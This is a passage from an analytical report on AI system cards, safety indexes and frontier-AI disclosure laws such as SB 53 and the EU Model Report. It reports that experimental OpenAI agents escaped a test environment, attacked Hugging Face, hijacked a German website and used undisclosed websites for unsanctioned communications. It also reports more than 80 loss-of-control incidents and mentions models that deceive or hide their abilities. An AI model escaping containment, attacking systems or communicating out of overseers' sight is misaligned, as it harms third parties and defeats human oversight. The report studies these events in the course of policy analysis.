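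The reviewers could also weight the six risk assessment indicators however they liked. An expert could therefore treat a missing biological test as more serious than a missing bug bounty, which the Stanford index does not allow. But this freedom also makes the grades impossible for outsiders to reproduce. FLI keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ reflects broad agreement or an average of a B+ and a D+.

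FLI acknowledges that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful, and that poor disclosure can look the same as poor practice. For example, xAI may have run tests on automated AI research and not published them. The survey can fill such gaps. FLI's evidence names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers for Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro report did not name the testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. In 2026, xAI did not answer the survey for the first time since the index began.

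### Which version of Grok did each group score?

Stanford CRFM lists Grok 3 as the model behind xAI's 14 points. xAI had published the Grok 4 card about four months before the index came out. Scoring Grok 4 instead would probably have earned xAI more points for risk evaluation, but it would have made little difference on most of the other indicators.

The Atlas dashboard lists Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the first of its six pages. Mamirov and colleagues also discuss the Grok 4.1 card in their paper, but it is unclear whether Grok 4.1 contributed to the 80% figure for xAI.

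FLI also used Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for the newer Grok 4.20 almost two months before FLI stopped collecting evidence. That card included an alignment audit and mentioned outside testers, so it might have improved the D- slightly. The choice of model affected other companies too. Because FLI chose Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic got no direct credit on that indicator for the virology trial it had reported for Mythos Preview. None of these scores covers Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6.

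Differences in model version cannot explain most of the disagreement. The same model, Grok 3, scores 14 in the Stanford index and 75.5 under the Atlas's weights. Llama 4's scores are also far apart, at 31 in the Stanford index and 77.5 in the Atlas for its Maverick version.

Changes between editions of an index also make trends hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F between two editions of its index. The earlier edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence collected up to November 8, 2025, before the release of Grok 4.1. By the next edition, FLI had a different Grok model to assess, two new indicators on real-world harm and military use, and no survey response from xAI. The lower grade therefore does not show that xAI's cards had become less informative.

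### Can anyone repeat the tests?

A detailed description of a test may not be enough for somebody else to run it. Reuel and colleagues built a database of about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. For most tests, they looked for two basic settings: temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the plan and limits the testers had used.

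Of the database's 213 results for GPT-5, 202 (95%) lacked at least one of the required settings. Published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Differences in how testers set up the model probably explain at least part of that range, but readers cannot check this without the settings.

OpenAI reported only 27 of the 213 results behind the 95% figure, and outside groups reported the other 186, so the figure is not a score for OpenAI's system card. The problem also extends well beyond GPT-5. Across the database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting.

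Developers disclosed less about their tests than outsiders did in a direct comparison. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside group reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Both figures are low, but developers have less excuse because they know exactly how they ran their own tests.

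These findings describe the database, which does not include every published result. Information can also be lost when people copy a result from a long report into a standard form. The check is cruder than STREAM, but no team of experts could apply STREAM to 102,000 results.

Reuel and colleagues' finding is compatible with GPT-5's full marks for safety evaluation on the Atlas dashboard, because OpenAI can discuss every topic on a list while most published GPT-5 results remain hard to repeat. A developer could also disclose every setting for a test that has little to do with real danger. Reuel and colleagues warn that companies might present complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation, so they chose not to give grades.

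## Which laws now require such reports, and have developers complied?

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish reports on new frontier models, and the EU has been able to enforce related duties since August. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking the California law several times. OpenAI denies it, and no penalty under that law was publicly known by early December.

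### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

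| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact it | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators and other steps under the safety framework |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
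| Models in internal use | No duty | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and its management | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
| Civil penalty | None in the act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

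A smaller frontier developer can therefore meet the reporting duty without publishing any safety results. A large one has to cover only "catastrophic" risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. Bias, hallucinations and most harm to individual users fall outside the definition.

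The developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The White House and Seoul pledges set no such deadline. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to any third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that a beta exists mainly for evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product it sells to the public.

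Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Legislators had considered an earlier, tougher version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal models confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis. In another analysis, Assembly staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach."

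### The EU's Model Report

The EU's equivalent document is mainly for the regulator. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most powerful models. In it, the developer explains how it assessed the risks, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer should send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

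OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the Model Report. Meta declined to sign. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, so a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

Under the European system, developers are also expected to keep the report up to date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

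The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outsiders cannot see Model Reports, so they cannot count how many arrived on time. They can check whether developers met a separate duty to publish a summary of each model's training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave most of the summaries it evaluated about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

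AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found one. Its count of missing summaries is preliminary. For instance, OpenAI may not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol is a modest modification of Luna. But the low grades are for published summaries, so they suggest that a legal duty to publish does not guarantee much information.

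### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so it can't have required any cards published before then, though companies may have been preparing for it.

Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and its later status is unconfirmed. The law firm Akerman described the bill that month as a middle course between telling developers what their models may say and leaving them alone.

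### What the laws leave to developers

SB 53 sets no minimum depth of testing. A large developer must summarize whatever assessments it carried out under its own framework, and under the act developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the best practice in the industry. They need not report the number of questions in a test, the version of the model, or the score that would have changed the company's conclusion. A system card could comply with the act and still fail nearly every criterion in STREAM, the checklist for reporting biological and chemical tests.

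The developer also writes the rules it has to follow. Its framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, but the act does not fix any. The framework also explains how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, which is the question in dispute over updates such as Google's Deep Think. The developer can weaken a rule as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so xAI's removal of its limit on dishonesty would be lawful on those terms.

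Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that this arrangement will push companies toward the weakest rules, because nobody independent checks compliance and a company that sets strict rules for itself loses ground to its rivals. She prefers a model closer to financial accounting, in which a specialist body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued by contrast that AI changes too fast for legislators to define good standards.

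Ball's point is persuasive for laws that require particular tests. Several biology benchmarks that developers used in 2025 were close to saturated a year later, and a law that required them would already be out of date. But some reporting rules would stay current much longer, because a developer will always be able to state which version it tested and whether the safeguards were on.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

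The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had released the model without them.

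OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had written in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinion that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

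Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work, so OpenAI could hardly be sure the new one fell short.

OpenAI's weakest point is the missing test. In the governance framework it published in May, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model did. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

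The claim of ambiguity may not help OpenAI much in court either. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a judge would still have to decide what the framework required.

This dispute was about safeguards, and OpenAI had published the card the critics relied on. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

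### Why companies keep two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one framework to comply with the law and another that they call voluntary. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's governance framework and its Preparedness Framework are separate for practical reasons. The laws have their own definitions of severe risk and computing-power thresholds, which may not match the way a company sorts its models. The governance framework is also both the framework California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's European one. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

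Companies also have a legal incentive to keep their more ambitious promises out of the California framework, because the Attorney General can enforce every firm promise in it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They can put those promises in a voluntary document and change them at less risk. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments remain in its voluntary policy. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

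If companies had to make every commitment legally binding, they might drop their ambitious ones, so the public could get more commitments from two documents, one binding and one not, than from a single binding one. Binding rules can also distort test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict form had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

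SB 53 bans a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk anywhere, including in voluntary documents. But OpenAI's cards are harder to use as evidence of compliance because they follow the structure of its Preparedness Framework, while the law requires OpenAI to follow its other framework.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of that mismatch. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI's governance framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI was supposed to place each new model in a tier from one to three for each risk. The cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September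 did not mention the tiers.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies' frameworks that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law only requires them to follow the rules they choose. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the governance framework shows how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements, but Nolan and Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI had not published the tiers.

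OpenAI's framework is less definite than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish them. For harmful manipulation, it defined no tiers and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand, so it is hard to call the missing tier there a breach.

For cyberattacks, a reader of the Astra card could make a good guess at the omitted tier. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and its description of Tier 3 in the governance framework covers much the same ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

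The allegation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI defined three tiers for that risk, although it called most of them exploratory. It also wrote that it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. SB 53 requires a summary of a developer's assessments under its legal framework, with the results. OpenAI could argue that the alignment section of the Astra card is such a summary, and a court might agree. But that section does not show whether OpenAI chose a tier or, if so, which one.

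OpenAI could also have recorded the tiers in a fuller report for regulators. It wrote in the framework that it documents its results in a Model Report, which it treats as California's transparency report. But California requires that report to be public, so a confidential version alone would not comply. OpenAI could add the tiers to each card in a few lines.

### What regulators have done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on November 16.

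The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, court orders, and the return of any improper profits. The amount per violation is far below SB 53's maximum penalty.

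SB 53 may be poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. Its reporting rules for loss of control apply if someone dies or is injured, and its definition of catastrophic harm starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. There is no sign that the attack came near either threshold. The law's ban on misleading statements could still be relevant, but the Unfair Competition Law also covers deceptive business practices.

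The suit does bear on how far readers can rely on developers' public accounts. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. The count doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer had identified, and that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

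Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other companies (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Congress has not passed a general AI law. If it does, that law could override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.

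### The Carnegie study

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, treats SB 53 as a first step (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes a division of work in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The study says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

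A longer system card is not enough unless somebody can test what the developer wrote in it. Singer and colleagues say that early decisions about the level of detail in safety frameworks and which companies to cover will shape California's approach for years. The OpenAI case shows how hard checking can be. Attorney General Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If he has trouble getting records with subpoena power, readers of system cards have little chance of getting them without it.

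Several contributors to the study have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. Michael Chen joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but the study is a view from inside the field.

### Did cards become more punctual or fuller?

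Developers were publishing system cards somewhat more punctually by the second half of 2026, but the improvement began some time after SB 53 took effect. Several releases that year may have missed the law's deadline.

| Release in 2026 | What the developer published | Open question under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February | A document on performance, but no new card | Was the model "substantially modified"? |
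| Grok 4.20 beta, February | A card dated April 7 | Was the beta mainly for evaluation? |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March | A card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | Was Pro a modified model or another way of running the same one? |
| Muse Spark, April | A report dated 20 days after release | Was an earlier version online at launch? |
| Grok 4.5, July | A card dated six days after release | Had SpaceXAI published the information elsewhere? |
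| Gemini 4 Argon, September | A full report in October, after vetted defenders had access | Had Google published the required information for that first group? |

None of these is a proven violation. A developer can put the required information on an ordinary web page, and the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used, so outsiders often cannot tell which models the law covers.

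xAI shows the clearest change. SB 53 was already in force when it released the Grok 4.20 beta weeks before publishing a card, but by Grok 4.6 the delay had disappeared. Google's main 2026 flagship also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing most of their cards on time, so the law had less to correct.

Cards also became fuller at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but SB 53 is a weak explanation for most of the added material. Anthropic was already publishing long cards before Newsom signed the act, and the summaries it requires don't take hundreds of pages. Much of the added material covers subjects outside the act, such as model welfare.

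The laws have affected documents related to the cards more clearly than the cards themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote entire frameworks for legal purposes. Microsoft's newer cards name a representative in Ireland.

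## What explains the uneven adoption?

The example set by rivals best explains what leading developers include in their cards, while criticism and law better explain when slower developers started to publish on time. But no pressure so far has produced a full card for every important release.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders call their theory of influence a "race to the top", in which one company's visible care about safety forces its rivals to match it or look careless. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "encouraging to see our peers come around to the same positions" that Anthropic had advocated for years. He meant policy positions, so the remark only indirectly supports the idea that one company's system cards improve another's.

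Matt Perault, who opposes most disclosure laws, expects a similar effect. In *AI Model Facts*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he suggests that other companies might mimic Anthropic's disclosures or try to produce something more useful. He compares this to how search and social media companies adopted transparency reports.

Several other pressures could have had the same result. Each should leave a different pattern.

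| Explanation | When cards should appear or improve | What they should contain | Who should lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a leader | Soon after a rival publishes a fuller card | The leader's subjects and tests | Companies that don't compete on safety |
| Government pressure | Around pledges and their deadlines | Risks that worry governments | Companies that promised nothing |
| Press and employee criticism | Soon after complaints | Whatever the critics missed | Companies that get little attention |
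| Business customers | As sales to companies grow | Security, reliability and suitable uses | Makers of consumer products |
| Shared staff and research culture | With a new company's first model | Familiar tests and outside testers | Companies outside the same circle |
| Law | As duties take effect | The items the law lists | Companies the law does not cover |

The content of the cards fits the race to the top well. xAI, for example, borrowed tests from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2025, before California's law took effect, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about their risk assessments, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did.

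One developer's good example does not seem to be enough to improve its rivals' system cards. Anthropic published a system card for Claude 3.7 in February 2025, but between that February and April, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta all released models with late or thin cards, or none at all. Bad examples may spread too, because each missing card makes the next omission less embarrassing.

Developers also seem more likely to follow a good example when they give up little by doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Fortune (2026) reported a similar view from experts, who said that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious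 rivals. Yet Anthropic's cards kept getting longer that year. Publishing a card takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but it doesn't threaten a developer's place at the frontier the way a pause could.

In a July 2026 discussion between two AI researchers, David Rein praised the norm of publishing long safety reports, and Andy Jones questioned how consistent it was. That month's releases support both views. Meta and OpenAI published long reports on Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6, but Grok 4.5's card came late and Inkling's contained little on safety.

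Rein's norm is real in that people notice when a company breaks it. In 2023, a missing system card would hardly have been news, but Fortune (2025) called the cards "industry-standard" when it criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without one.

### Other pressures to publish

Government pressure does not explain the uneven adoption well. The first system cards came before the White House pledges, and whether a company signed a pledge does not reliably predict what it publishes.

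Deadlines can get companies to publish safety frameworks, but not always complete ones. METR dates the first frameworks to September 2023, and most of the others followed only after companies agreed at Seoul to a February 2025 deadline. It seems that a few companies invented the practice and a government-backed promise then spread it. But xAI met the deadline with a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version six months later.

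By mid-2026, the US government had become more directly involved in model releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI said the government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow time for safety evaluations. Arrangements like these give officials information before a release but do not require the company to tell the public anything, so government pressure could increase without improving system cards.

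Press criticism fits the timing of disclosures better. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within eight days of Fortune's article about its absence, although it had already promised one. xAI published its Grok 4 card about a month after Fortune's complaint. OpenAI also clarified its o1 tests after a commentator questioned them. But OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1 despite criticism, so a company can still withhold a card if it is willing to tolerate complaints.

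The press may also have influenced OpenAI's position on disclosure in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for a duty to notify organizations when a model under test breaks into their systems and does material harm. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that his statement followed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communications. OpenAI officials had also known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website, and had not made it public. Lehane, however, attributed OpenAI's new support for some state bills to a recent jump in what its models could do. Both reasons are plausible, and the order of events cannot show which mattered more.

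Employees can criticize their companies with more authority than journalists can, and the most serious critics may resign. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) mentions two researchers who publicly warned about the danger of AI that September: Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind. Their warnings were about AI itself, so there is little reason to credit them with any particular system card.

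Of the possible explanations, demand from business customers fits the evidence worst. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, yet its documents include little about severe risks. SpaceXAI stopped reporting how often hidden instructions hijacked its model just as it began to promote Grok for agent work, a use for which businesses would most want that information. Customers seem to get the information they need to use a product, such as prices, languages and benchmark scores.

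Developers still have a commercial reason to appear trustworthy. Lehane wrote that being ahead technically "will matter little" if people and institutions do not trust AI enough to adopt it. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for the whole market, comparing AI disclosure with the financial reporting standards that helped securities markets grow. That benefit depends on standardization, which system cards lack, so a card can help its developer's reputation without helping customers compare developers.

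Much of what cards have in common comes from shared staff and research culture. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the same nonprofit tested early models from both companies, and people still move between them (Coxon had worked at both). Thinking Machines Lab, led by a former OpenAI executive, published a card with its first model. The Chinese developers' reports follow the tradition of the engineering paper and share its strengths and gaps. DeepSeek added safety results to its R1 paper after a journal's reviewers asked for them, as one would expect of a company that follows the norms of academic research.

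xAI is the awkward case. Musk helped found OpenAI, and xAI had a prominent safety researcher as an adviser, but it released several models without cards. Contact with people who write cards evidently does not ensure that a company will make time to write one.

Law could not have caused the cards of 2023 and 2024, but it explains some documents from 2026 well. OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework as an account of how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". xAI's shorter delays also fit this explanation. But developers also influenced the law. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 because it thought disclosure was the right first step while the risks were still unclear. California then allowed a system card to serve as the required report. Legislation thus completed a kind of race to the top by turning the leaders' voluntary practice into a legal minimum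 for the companies behind them.

The first Grok card shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It appeared in August 2025, three months after Anthropic's long Claude 4 card, a month after the press criticism of Grok 4, and less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. xAI had also not yet published the full safety framework it had promised at Seoul. Any of these could have prompted the card, and xAI did not say which did.

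### Reasons to publish less

Competition leaves developers less time to write system cards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI developers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Fast releases better explain why so many variants and updates get only an addendum, or a reference to another model's results, than why cards are delayed. Delays mostly shrank in 2026, even though new models came out every few weeks.

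Perault emphasizes cost. He argues that a large company can assign lawyers and policy staff to a disclosure, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. But some large companies have lagged behind smaller ones. Google and Meta could easily have afforded better cards in the spring of 2025, and the much smaller Thinking Machines Lab had one ready for its first model. Cost better explains why some cards are thin than why others are missing, because trials with people cost far more than public benchmarks.

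Developers also worry about helping attackers and competitors. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed that auditors submit their final reports confidentially, to prevent "misuse of sensitive security findings" and protect intellectual property. A developer with these worries would likely withhold training methods and the details of biology tests, as most American developers do. The worry about competitors is a weaker reason than it seems, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their training methods and continue to compete. Neither worry explains why a card would leave out the version of the model tested or how often the model refused harmful requests.

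Companies may also fear that their own statements will be used against them. Perault notes that disclosure laws can punish inaccurate or incomplete information, so a company has to spend heavily to avoid mistakes. He also thinks many such laws are unconstitutional. A federal appeals court ruled against California laws that made companies assess risks to children (*NetChoice v. Bonta*) or report on how they moderated content (*X Corp. v. Bonta*), on the grounds that the laws forced companies to express opinions on disputed subjects. Perault argues that forcing AI developers to speculate about future risks has the same defect.

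On that reasoning, a state could more safely require developers to publish a release date or a benchmark score than a judgment about whether a model is safe. But that judgment is often the most useful part of a system card, because few readers can interpret a virology score on their own.

After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, companies became warier of making promises, as xAI's and Anthropic's newer frameworks show, but their system cards kept growing. Fear of legal exposure therefore seems to discourage promises more than the reporting of findings. An accurate report of a bad result carries little legal risk unless it also shows that the company broke its own rules. Gallagher doubts that companies fear the law much, since its maximum penalty is tiny compared with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

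Finally, a developer may doubt that anybody reads the cards. Perault says many disclosure mandates would offer "minimal benefit to end users" and proposes a short fact sheet with details such as the release date, supported languages, headquarters location and scores on standard benchmarks. The fact sheet would suit an ordinary customer better than a 300-page card, but it would leave out dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably don't share his doubt, since they haven't shortened their cards. Mistral and Cohere seem to write their documents more for the people installing the model.

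### Are the cards marketing?

A company can use a card to reassure or impress the public. Samadi warns that weak cards make safety language "too fluent" and can become "institutional self-description", so that readers' confidence no longer depends on the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic practices "doom marketing", presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous.

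The usual reply to the claim that system cards are marketing is that they contain findings developers would have preferred not to report. Some of these findings are weaker evidence than they look. If a card reports that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, for example, customers can also take that as a sign that the model is powerful. Findings that make a model look unreliable are more convincing, because they don't help sell it. Meta reported Muse Spark's poor result on agentic misalignment, and xAI published a dishonesty rate well above its own limit.

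A system card can put a reassuring summary ahead of an awkward finding. In the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". Gallagher found that OpenAI admitted on page 29 that these safeguards might not appear to meet its own standard. Developers can also stop running a test after a bad result, as SpaceXAI did with AgentDojo. Cards are more than advertising, since they include unwelcome findings, but the company still chooses which bad news to include and where to put it.

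### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would share their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Later, developers could offer a model in the United States only if it passed the body's tests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that, according to Hassabis, the leaders of the other major developers broadly agreed.

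The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says the three companies were already discussing the body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. By late September, they planned to go ahead without government oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

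The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the reported list doesn't include a common format for cards. Hassabis's original proposal only "encouraged" developers to publish "model cards with technical details", which his own company and its two partners already do. Google's June paper called for standardized documents, "such as model cards", but for auditors whose reports would stay confidential. The companies could therefore end up giving auditors standardized documents while their public cards remain as varied as they are now.

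Common testing standards would still help readers if the companies published the scores, but they may not. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the companies have not said what would happen to a member that ignored the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three companies, already has a mandate to identify best practices and support standards, but its members' system cards are still hard to compare.

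The body's founding companies need it least, so it would do little about uneven adoption unless xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers joined. Some companies may also see it as a threat. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier and put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which partly addresses his objection. It is unclear whether the version without government oversight would keep either provision.

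A shared format could also come from international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to turn those standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Appia is meant to produce evidence that people can reuse across models from different developers. Such evidence is closer to what readers of system cards lack, though Appia too seems designed mainly for assessors.
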